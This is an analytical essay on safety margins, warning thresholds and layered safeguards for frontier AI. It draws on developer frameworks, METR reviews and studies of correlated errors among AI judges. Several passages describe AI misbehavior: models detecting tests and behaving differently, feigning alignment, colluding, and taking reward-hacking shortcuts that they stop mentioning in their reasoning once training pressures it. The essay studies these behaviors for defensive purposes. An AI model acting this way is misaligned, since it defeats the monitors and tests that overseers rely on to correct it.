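A smith can measure a chain's capacity in tonnes by hanging weights on it until a link breaks. The developer of an AI system has no such scale and must first decide what counts as the load and what counts as the capacity. There are two reasonable ways to define them.

In the first, the load is the capability of the model, the trained program at the center of the system. A more capable model puts more load on the safeguards because it can give a criminal more help and do more damage if it acts against its developer's wishes. The capacity is the highest capability at which testers have shown that the safeguards work. If they tried a monitoring program only on models that hid their mistakes clumsily, they know little about how well it would work on a model that hid them well.

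In the second measure, the load is the difficulty of the situations the system meets in use, and the capacity is the difficulty it has handled in tests. A coding assistant that has passed tests lasting an hour has no proven margin for a job lasting a week. A developer needs both measures, because the first suits misuse and sabotage and the second suits ordinary errors.

### Where the comparison breaks down

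A safety factor needs load and capacity in the same unit, and AI developers have no such unit. The nearest thing to a common scale for capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests. Epoch AI (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 in November, 5 points above the previous best of 169. The ratio of the two scores, 1.03, is meaningless because the scale's zero is arbitrary, so a margin on this scale has to be a difference in points. The index doesn't score safeguards, so nobody can look up the level at which a given filter stops being good enough.

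The difficulty of a situation is no easier to measure, and human judgment is a poor guide to it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) compared people and AI models on 19 kinds of elementary question and found a correlation of −0.64 between their accuracies. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. One of the models' weakest areas was counting objects in pictures, which people found easy.

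The load also rises with each new generation of models because AI developers are trying to raise capability, whereas building a better bridge doesn't make the wind blow harder. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best score had grown by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate a margin of 10 points lasts less than nine months, even if the safeguards stay as good as they were.

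Finally, a model may behave differently when its instructions suggest that it is being tested, whereas a steel link bears the same load in a laboratory as on a winch. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) offers no guarantees about a technology that "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". A margin measured on such a model could be as illusory as the one for the Shuttle's O-rings.

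### Warning levels in the companies' frameworks

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each have a framework that lists dangerous capabilities and the safeguards required for them. To have the safeguards ready in time, a company needs a buffer, a margin between a warning level of capability and the dangerous level.

Anthropic's first policy, published in 2023, called for tests that would leave a margin of a sixfold increase in scale before a model became dangerous. In an October 2024 update, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this margin. It had relied on observation and rough predictions because its techniques could not predict margins with confidence. The same update lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six.

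Version 3.4 of the policy took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. Its most precise numbers define a dangerous level of capability, not a margin below it. A model crosses the threshold for automated research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of 5. The company would also consider the threshold crossed if AI capabilities improved, or it expected them to improve, at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because AI was doing much of the research. The earlier rate is the fastest over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. The policy adds that earlier thresholds with less demanding safeguards may make sense.

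Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It also promises an extra analysis within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than the models it has already analyzed. That shortens the interval for the most worrying models if the company recognizes them.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, uses "critical capability levels" and early-warning evaluations with an alert threshold. The threshold is meant to show that a model might reach a critical level before the next round of tests. If progress speeds up, the company can test more often or move the threshold. Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, and in April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in some domains. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's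 Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the addition but objects that the framework still depends on the company's own judgment, with little outside accountability.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds. The company does not release a model that reaches the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. Reaching the High level therefore serves in part as a warning of the Critical level. In a statement about critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI says it strengthened its safeguards in June 2025 as its models approached the High level for biology, and that it is now applying the same principle to hacking. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework remains the foundation of its approach, alongside a new document for legal requirements.

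### The size of a buffer

Suppose that a model scores just below the warning level. The company will not test again until the next scheduled evaluation, and capability will keep growing in the meantime. The test may also have understated what the model can do. The buffer therefore has to be at least

buffer = growth rate × interval between evaluations + test error

If scores grow 14 points a year, tests are six months apart and a test may read 3 points too low (a figure used only as an example), the buffer is 7 + 3, or 10 points. If the company needs another three months to install safeguards and keeps deploying stronger models during that time, it has to add another 3.5 points for growth.

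| Growth per year | Interval | Buffer if safeguards are ready | Buffer if safeguards take three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 points | 3 months | 6.5 | 10 |
| 14 points | 6 months | 10 | 13.5 |
| 28 points | 3 months | 10 | 17 |
| 28 points | 6 months | 17 | 24 |

If the dangerous level were 190, a buffer of 10 would put the warning at 180, which no public model had reached by mid-November 2026. A buffer of 24 would put it at 166, below the previous record of 169, and the company would already have to treat its best models as past the warning level. The company bears a safety tax on every model between the warning and the dangerous level, so it has a reason to keep the buffer small.

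The November record is a reason not to make the buffer too small. One release raised the best score by 5 points, which would have taken more than four months at the earlier rate, and Epoch AI found that it beat the trend. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it within days. Two models are too few to show that growth has permanently sped up, but capability rises in steps as companies finish new models, so a buffer has to cover fast growth as well as average growth. Anthropic also counts a doubled rate of progress among its signs of danger, and a buffer based on the old rate would be too small once progress had doubled in speed.

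Anthropic's abandoned sixfold buffer has the same weakness. The current policy's example of an ordinary year has "effective" scale growing ninefold, with a threefold gain from extra computing power multiplied by a threefold gain from better algorithms. At that rate, scale triples in six months, and a sixfold buffer leaves a factor of 2 for test error. At twice the rate, scale grows ninefold in six months, and a model would use up the buffer in less than five months.

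A promise to stop development makes the last column of the table unnecessary. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause if it could not install adequate safeguards before its models reached the next level. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to do so whatever its competitors do, arguing that if one company paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay if it has a clear lead. The argument may be right, but in the example a company that might not stop needs 13.5 points instead of 10.

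Companies can also reduce the buffer they need. Testing every three months instead of every six reduces it by 3.5 points at the old rate and 7 at the doubled one. Preparing safeguards in advance reduces it by the same amount again. Slowing down helps too, and Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing part of their training to improve safety.

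The calculation assumes that someone knows which score is dangerous and that dangerous abilities grow in step with the general index, but neither is established. A model could improve at hacking by the equivalent of a year's progress while its overall score rose by only a few points. Cotra writes that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to set a confident limit on the risk even over a few months. The formula is more useful for showing that a proposed buffer is too small than for proving that one is large enough.

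### What a clean test record can support

For the second kind of margin, the difficulty of situations, the basic evidence is a count of failures in tests. If a system fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. So a clean record of n trials allows a tester to say, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below about

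3/n

A record of 300 trials without a failure supports a failure rate below 1 in 100, and 3,000 such trials support a rate below 1 in 1,000. A tester would need 300,000 trials without a failure to support the rate of 1 in 100,000 that each link of the hundred-link chain needed. A single failure in n trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

These limits are loose for a widely used system. If people use it a million times a day, 3,000 trials without a failure are consistent with almost a thousand failures a day. A structural engineer can often learn more by loading a part well beyond its expected load and measuring how much it bears. An AI tester can also try harder situations than the system will meet in use, but without a scale of difficulty, success there doesn't show how large the margin is in easier ones.

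The bound also applies only to situations like those in the tests. A low average failure rate offers little protection against an attacker who searches for the one request that gets past a filter. Even without an attacker, the bound is weaker if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Suppose a model would misbehave once in 100 real uses but never when it detects a test, and only 5 percent of the tests pass for real use. The tester will then see about one failure in 2,000 trials, and has a more than 20 percent chance of seeing none in 3,000. Only about 150 of those 3,000 trials provide evidence about real use, and 150 trials without a failure support a failure rate below 1 in 50. Making the tests more realistic would improve the evidence with much less effort than running more of them.

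### Sixteen correct answers in a row

Kelly and colleagues at Google measured how far a good average can differ from consistent performance. Their exam has 136 families of four questions. Each family has an original question, which at least three of four people had answered correctly, and three variants that change details such as names or layout but keep the logic. They asked each of 18 models all 544 questions six times and estimated how often a model would answer every question in a family correctly four times, which requires 16 correct answers in a row.

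The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try, but on average they gave 16 correct answers in only 86 percent of families. The last column below shows what the result would be if every answer had the same, independent chance of being wrong.

| Model | Single try | All 16 correct | All 16 correct, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
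| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

Claude Opus 5.5 is less than 7 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and more than 29 points behind on consistency. Refusals to answer, which count as failures, account for about 4 points of the consistency gap. The consistency gap is the one that matters for a job that needs many correct steps.

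All four models were more consistent than they would have been if their errors were independent, because the errors are concentrated in particular questions. About half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the other half from questions that it sometimes got right. This concentration helps most users, but testers can easily miss a question that always causes failure. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, and 72 percent of the answers to it were wrong, compared with 3 percent for the other three variants. A tester who used only those three would have underestimated the error rate on the fourth by a factor of about 20, although all four have the same logic.

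Concentrated errors also mean that a test contains fewer independent trials than answers. If a model answered all 544 questions correctly six times each, its 3,264 correct answers would support a failure rate below about 1 in 1,100 only if they were all independent. Six runs of the same question are not independent, and failures within a family were somewhat correlated, by up to 0.20 among the best models. Counting each question's six runs as one trial and correcting for the correlation in the usual way leaves about 340 independent trials, which support a failure rate below only about 1 in 110.

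A model's consistency also depends on how much time it is given for reasoning. With less time, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon each lost between 18 and 20 percentage points of consistency. If a company tests a model at its highest setting but sells it at a cheaper one, the results don't measure the consistency of the product it sells.

Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so ordinary questions would probably produce fewer errors. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures, which is weak evidence about a safeguard that reads text. The percentages therefore don't carry over to safety tests, but safeguard testers can copy the method by varying each case slightly and running every version several times.

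### Where Anthropic's margin lay

The evaluation group METR has examined one company's argument that its margin is adequate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gave a low rating to the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. The previous report had rated this risk "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic first argues that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", but acknowledges that they might be stronger than it believes, change suddenly with scale, or recognize tests more often than it thinks.

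METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed in October that the risk as of July was probably low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because the safeguards or alignment training had worked. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

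In the terms used for chains, the reviewers were confident in the margin because the load was light, but they had much less evidence about the capacity of the safeguards. A safe record under a light load doesn't show that the safeguards can bear a heavier one. Under Anthropic's policy, an early argument for safety may rest heavily on limited capabilities, but other evidence should take over as the risk becomes harder to rule out. Until then, each stronger model reduces the margin even if the safeguards work exactly as before.

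Such a margin also depends on knowing how capable the model is. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on its abilities. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not set an upper limit with those tasks, so the test error in the buffer formula has no known maximum. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it sometimes misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success. Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research have also reached their ceiling, according to the same blog post. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November update from METR (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns that these capabilities are getting harder to measure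 as they grow.

METR had questioned the evidence for a low rating before. In May, METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models had a very low chance of causing a catastrophe by automating research, but found the case in Anthropic's February report inadequate. That case relied partly on a small survey of staff, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

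METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. A model should reach a warning threshold while the risk is still low, so this would not be a failure of the threshold. But a warning is useful only if the company recognizes it in time. At the old rate, the best score would rise by more than 4 points in the almost four months between July 15 and the review.

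## Dividing effort among AI safeguards

A company that knows how large a margin it needs still has to decide which safeguards should provide it. Developers use several at once because none is dependable alone. Google DeepMind (2025) writes that no model is completely immune to attack, and that the company uses multiple layers of defense to make attacks harder and more expensive.

### The layers in use

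*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for AI that matches the best skilled adults at most mental work. The plan focuses on misuse, in which a person uses a model to do harm, and on misalignment.

The plan has two lines of defense against misalignment. Developers first try to train a model that pursues the right goals. In case that fails, they also treat the model like an employee they can't trust, limiting what it can reach and watching what it does. A monitor that uses little compute checks everything and passes the most suspicious cases to a stronger one that uses more. Many of these measures also work against misuse.

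| Layer | What it does | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and pursue the intended goals | Graders who can tell good behavior from bad |
| Testing | Looks for dangerous abilities and behavior before release | Tests that resemble real use |
| Access limits | Restrict who can use the model and what the model can reach | Correct permissions |
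| Filters | Block harmful requests, answers or actions | Running on all the traffic |
| Monitoring | Reviews what the model did and, where possible, its reasoning | Records that reflect what happened |
| Incident response | Closes accounts, limits damage and repairs the flaw | Someone noticing in time |

Company documents from 2026 describe much the same safeguards. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers training, safeguards that act while the model runs, monitoring after release, access for trusted users and testing by outsiders. A risk document from Anthropic adds sandboxes (closed environments for running a model) and AI-assisted review of code changes. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) also covers monitoring of training data.

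A layer on this list may still protect much less than its owner thinks. After several cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behavior involved in the incidents.

Filters can also fail because nobody switches them on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters against biological weapons did not run on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms, which about 50,000 people had access to, from May 2025 until April 2026. Better filters would not have helped there. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company has separately extended its monitoring to most of its staff's use of AI agents and is building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker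 safeguards.

### Seven methods and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask whether methods for the first line of defense would fail under the same conditions. They chose seven methods to represent four influential approaches, and left out monitoring, testing and governance:

- Human feedback: people rate a model's answers, and training favors the kind they rate highly.
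- AI feedback: another model does the rating, following written principles.
- Weak-to-strong training: a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model.
- Debate: two models argue opposite sides in front of a human judge.
- Representation engineering: researchers find patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken them.
- Iterated amplification: a person splits a hard task into pieces that weaker AIs can do, and their combined work trains a stronger AI.
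- Scientist AI: a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals of its own.

Dung and Mai then list seven conditions under which a method might fail. The first is a safety tax that developers can't or won't bear. The next three are that capability grows to extremes or in sudden leaps, that models learn early in training to feign good behavior, and that several models collude. The fifth is "emergent misalignment", in which training on one narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, leads to bad behavior in many other areas. The last two are that checking an answer is about as hard as producing it, and that good behavior in training does not carry over to new situations.

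The table shows which methods they consider exposed to each condition.

| Method | Safety tax | Leaps | Feigning | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard checking | New situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AI feedback | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
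| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |

Human feedback has a low safety tax because it also makes models more useful and less offensive, which companies want anyway. It stops working when people can't tell a good answer from a bad one. AI feedback and weak-to-strong training also have a low safety tax, but they fit into the same training process and keep the same weaknesses. They also involve a second AI, which might collude with the first. A company that added both to human feedback would still have all five exposures in the first row. If it added representation engineering instead, only feigning and new situations would remain. Debate and representation engineering together would leave only new situations, if developers can combine them,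 which nobody has shown.

Dung and Mai recommend research on methods that fail differently, even if some of those methods fail more often. They point out that ten independent methods, each failing one time in ten, would all fail together once in 10 billion times. By the common-cause formula, they would all fail together about once in 100 times if a tenth of each method's failures came from a cause shared by all ten.

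The safety tax limits this advice. Unlike the other six conditions, it can't be offset by adding a second method, because a method adds no protection if nobody is willing to use it. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have few other weaknesses, but Scientist AI would probably be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, and iterated amplification needs a person to break down every task. Dung and Mai expect private companies to avoid both for fear of falling behind, so they suggest public funding.

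Suppose a cheap method that every developer uses removes half of the total risk, while an expensive method removes 90 percent of the risk from the developers who use it. If those developers account for a fifth of the total risk, the expensive method removes only 18 percent of the total. It becomes the better choice when they account for more than about 56 percent. For misuse, the expensive method may remove less risk than this calculation implies, since Shah and colleagues note that a criminal can switch to a less secure developer's model.

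In Google DeepMind's plan, Shah and colleagues favor methods that fit the current training process, because they think very powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030 and want safeguards they can install quickly. Dung and Mai expect most of these methods to fail together. Both positions are reasonable, and the choice between them depends on how much time is left, since a method that takes ten years to develop won't help if the danger arrives in four. Shah and colleagues also think slower research is worth funding, but not as a company's main approach.

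The table rests on Dung and Mai's judgment. They ran no experiments and call their analysis exploratory, and their text disagrees with the table in several places. The table lists iterated amplification as not exposed to feigning or collusion, but they write that it may be prone to both, which would raise its exposures from two to four. They count leaps in capability as a failure mode of Scientist AI in the text, but mark it "unclear" in the table. In their discussion, they describe representation engineering as exposed only to feigning, although they earlier called dangerous behavior in new situations a key failure mode for it. Counting exposures also gives likely and remote failures equal weight. The broad finding still holds because it depends on three cheap methods sharing one training process, but the ranking of the other four is much less secure.

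### How often models make the same mistakes

Companies increasingly use AI models to grade and monitor other models, and researchers can measure how often such models err together. If two models' errors have a correlation of 0, a mistake by one is no guide to mistakes by the other. If the correlation is 1, they always err together. A panel of n models with an average correlation of ρ provides about as much evidence as

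n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

independent models. This number can never exceed 1/ρ, however many models join the panel.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. All nine models disagreed with the majority of 100 human readers on 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When the nine were unanimous, they were wrong 9 percent of the time, whereas independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never all have been wrong together. The best single model did as well as the whole panel, and more elaborate ways of counting the votes barely helped.

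Stronger models are not more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies. The models picked the better of two answers 92 percent of the time on average, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have: when one missed a case, another missed it about 60 percent of the time, rather than 8 percent. In the common-cause formula, more than half of their failures were shared, compared with a tenth for typical hardware.

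Two other papers suggest the same conclusion. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and instructions to check labels for online shopping, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts.

| Source and task | Models or versions | Average correlation of errors | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, relations between sentences | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
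| Hossain and colleagues, better answer | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues, safety dataset | 3 | 0.60 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE*, shopping labels | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, forecasts | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |

Forecasting errors among people typically have a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.3, according to *The Oracle's Fingerprint*.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern on a much larger scale. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. If they had picked at random, they would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

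Mistakes in the answer keys may explain some of this agreement, though probably not all of it, even among the best models. Suppose that 3 percent of the reference answers are wrong and that each model independently errs on 5 percent of the questions. The models will seem to err together whenever they correctly reject a bad reference answer, and their measured errors will have a correlation of about 0.33. The more accurate the models are, the larger the share of their measured errors that comes from the key. Hossain and colleagues found that scrambling up to 10 percent of the reference answers hardly changed the correlation among their weaker models, but that result may not apply to models that are right 92 percent of the time.

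Mixing strong and weak models makes a panel's judges more independent. In the same experiments, the correlation between the errors of strong models and small open models was only 0.07. Adding five small models to six strong ones made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. On the safety dataset, this raised the accuracy of the panel's vote from 67 to 71 percent. But on the other dataset, the three strongest models voting alone were more accurate than the mixed panel, at 93 percent against 91.5, because the weak models outvoted them too often.

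The fact that two models come from different companies is weak evidence that they will catch different mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reviews experiments in which AI models wrote several versions of the same program. In one, a majority vote among three versions cut average failures from about 387 to 131, roughly a threefold improvement, compared with eighteenfold for students' programs in the 1980s. In another, combining models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the models failed independently.

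A safeguard that doesn't depend on a model's judgment is less likely to fail at the same time as those that do. A program without permission to delete a database can't delete it, even if the model and its monitor both misread an instruction. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues for such limits alongside defenses built into the model, and concedes that they take engineering work and can make the system slower or less useful. A capable model might also find weaknesses in the limits, but it would have to defeat a different kind of protection.

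### Pressure that hid the problem

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors can read it. A model usually needs this written reasoning to succeed on hard tasks, so the text is likely to contain what a monitor has to see. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) calls the written reasoning very useful for supervision and describes a tentative agreement among companies to preserve it.

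During training, models sometimes find shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly, and developers try to discourage them. If training also puts pressure on the written reasoning, a model can learn to stop mentioning its shortcuts. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's October 2026 safety report, in which Google estimated this effect from a small training run that was not part of any released model. Words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less common during the run, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

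Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26 percent, so the model did not appear to be cheating less. If the number of shortcuts grew at that rate, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. About 11 of the first 100 were silent, compared with about 46 of the last 126. Silent shortcuts would then have quadrupled, while those the model admitted to fell by only about a tenth. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have recorded a large improvement even though the problem had got worse.

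This is one small run, but in a similar run where the training process could no longer see the reasoning, Google found that mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. That supports Google's explanation that pressure on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning shortcuts. Shah and colleagues had warned of this effect in 2025, when they advised against using a monitor's findings to train the model being monitored. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists Anthropic's disclosure that it, too, had exposed its models' reasoning to considerable grading pressure.

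Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, gives a general reason to expect this. If a violation gains a model g points, and a penalty of P points follows whenever a monitor catches it, which happens with probability d, then training favors the violation when

g > d·P

Suppose a model gains 1 point by taking a shortcut and is penalized 4 points if a monitor catches it. Taking the shortcut raises the model's average score if the monitor catches it less than a quarter of the time. If the monitor catches 60 percent of obvious shortcuts and 10 percent of subtle ones, the model loses an average of 1.4 points on each obvious shortcut and gains 0.6 on each subtle one. Training will make obvious shortcuts rare and subtle ones common. Baum concludes that more training can make a model less safe, and that better monitors help but don't remove the incentive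 to take shortcuts.

When British banks protected card purchases in shops, criminals deliberately shifted their fraud to new targets. A similar shift can happen in a model without intent, because training keeps whatever behavior scores well.

Falling counts of bad behavior are ambiguous. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This may be real progress, but counts of visible cheating would also fall if models had learned to cheat less visibly. A company can tell the two apart only if it keeps at least one check that has never influenced training. Developers have to avoid training against that check, even though doing so is an obvious way to improve their scores, because the check would then lose its value.

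Monitors may also lose access to readable reasoning for other reasons, such as new model designs that reason without words. Shah and Farquhar expect to rely next on AI control, the second line of defense, which is meant to work even if the model is misaligned. A company that waits until then to build AI control will have to build it quickly.

### An example budget

The evidence so far suggests giving every layer a minimum of effort, putting extra effort where tests show that it achieves most, and keeping a reserve for reducing the causes of failure that all the layers share. This is a hedged allocation like the one for the four failure modes, with the reserve added. The following numbers are invented to show what the answer depends on.

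A company has 100 units of effort to divide among three layers: training, monitoring and containment. Containment here includes access limits and incident response. The question is how often harm still occurs in situations where an unprotected model would cause it.

- Training and containment each fail with probability 10/(10 + x) after x units of effort, so 10 units bring failures down to a half and 40 units to a fifth.
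- Effort on monitoring goes further. Its chance of failing is the square of the same fraction, so 10 units bring it down to a quarter and 40 units to 1 in 25.
- In one situation in 100, a common cause defeats all three layers. Effort on common causes multiplies this chance by 10/(10 + x), so 20 units reduce it to 1 in 300.

The table gives the chance of harm under four plans. The last three columns each change one assumption.

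| Plan | As assumed | Common cause ten times rarer | Work on common causes achieves nothing | Monitoring turns out useless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 on monitoring | 1 in 55 | 1 in 108 | 1 in 55 | Every time |
| A third on each layer | 1 in 78 | 1 in 261 | 1 in 78 | 1 in 16 |
| 20 in reserve, the rest shared equally | 1 in 113 | 1 in 171 | 1 in 65 | 1 in 13 |
| 20 on each layer, 20 extra on monitoring, 20 in reserve | 1 in 129 | 1 in 209 | 1 in 69 | 1 in 9 |

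The last plan is the best of the four if the assumptions are right. Its minimum matters because the first units of effort in a layer reduce risk the most. If the company moved containment's 20 units to monitoring, the chance of harm would rise from 1 in 129 to 1 in 99, even though monitoring makes better use of effort. If monitoring then turned out to be useless, the chance would be 1 in 3, compared with 1 in 9 if containment had kept its units.

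With equal layers, a reserve is worthwhile if the common cause of failure occurs in more than about 1 in 250 situations. If it occurred in 5 in 100, which is closer to the measured error rates of leading models, the last plan would reduce the chance of harm to 1 in 48, compared with 1 in 19 for equal layers and no reserve. The reserve is a mistake if nobody knows how to reduce the common cause, or if the company has little to spend. With a budget of only 30 units, equal layers without a reserve lead to harm in 1 in 14 situations. Setting aside a fifth of that budget raises the rate to 1 in 10, because the layers are still too weak.

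The extra 20 units for monitoring are the hardest part of the plan to justify, because they are worthwhile only if the company thinks there is less than about a 3 percent chance that monitoring is useless. Given Google's result, a company would have trouble defending that estimate if its monitor reads a model's reasoning and its training has put pressure on that reasoning. Such a company should spread the extra effort evenly or put it into a check that doesn't rely on the reasoning.

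When harm requires every layer to fail, a unit of effort does the most good in the layer where it reduces failures by the largest proportion, even though that layer may already work fairly well. In a chain, where one failure is enough to cause harm, the weakest link usually comes first. Developers can estimate how much a safeguard contributes by changing one at a time and measuring the result. For example, the Google DeepMind paper *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* reports that supervised fine-tuning, or training on example answers, shapes much of how safely Gemini behaves. Such measurements are a better guide to where extra effort should go than a general sense of which stage matters.

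The reserve can go toward monitors built from different data, limits enforced by ordinary software, regular checks that every filter is running, or independent testers. Shah and colleagues recommend separating those who attack a safeguard from those who build it, because a team that does both may bring the same blind spots to each task.

### One method or many

A company could instead put nearly all its effort into one method and try to understand it thoroughly. Some of the evidence on AI judges favors this. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best single model judged answers correctly 89.55 percent of the time, and the best panel of three reached 89.61 percent using three times the computation. No debate among the models beat its strongest member. But the panel of 21 in *SynthAVE* did better than any of its members. A panel helps if its members make different mistakes, and otherwise it mostly adds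 computation.

Concentrating effort on one safeguard has another advantage, which is that engineers who know exactly how it works can predict when it will fail, whereas six half-understood safeguards may interfere with one another. But the engineers' understanding may be wrong. How much this matters depends on whether the company can recover from the first failure and learn from it.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a single method fails in 1 of every 10,000 dangerous situations if the company understands it correctly, and in half of them if it doesn't. Suppose also that a stack of imperfect layers fails in 1 of every 1,000 in either case.

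If the harm is recoverable and visible, the company soon discovers any misunderstanding. Over 10,000 situations, a single method that the company understands correctly fails about once, and the layers fail about 10 times. If the company is mistaken about the method, it sees a failure almost at once, switches to the layers and has about 11 failures in total. The single method is then the better choice unless the company thinks it is at least 90 percent likely to be mistaken.

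When a single failure is irreversible, the company can't switch methods afterward. Over 100 situations, the single method carries about a 1 percent chance of catastrophe if the company is right about it and near certainty if it is wrong, compared with 9.5 percent for the layers. The company should therefore rely on the single method only if its chance of being wrong is below about 9 percent. Researchers are not close to that level of confidence. Shah and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they were far from being able to certify a model's safety by analyzing its inner workings, and Anthropic still called alignment "unsettled science" in September 2026. METR's reviewers based their confidence in Anthropic's models mainly on the models' limited abilities, a protection that will shrink as the models become more capable. For irreversible harm, many imperfect layers are the better choice for now, as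 long as they don't share most of their failures.

A company should also use layers when harm is recoverable but failures are hidden. In the example with 10,000 situations, a company that was mistaken about its single method and never noticed the failures would suffer about 5,000 of them. The single method would then be the better choice only if the chance of a mistake were below about 0.2 percent, compared with 90 percent when failures are visible. A company that wants to rely on one method should therefore first set up an independent way to detect that method's failures.

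Shah and colleagues make a similar distinction. For most risks, they recommend releasing a technology in stages and adding safeguards for the problems that occur. For severe harm, they recommend taking precautions in advance, and accept that some will prove unnecessary or even counterproductive because the evidence for them is thin. Releasing a model in stages can also help with severe risks if the early stages expose the same weaknesses that later ones would, while the model has too little access to do irreversible damage.
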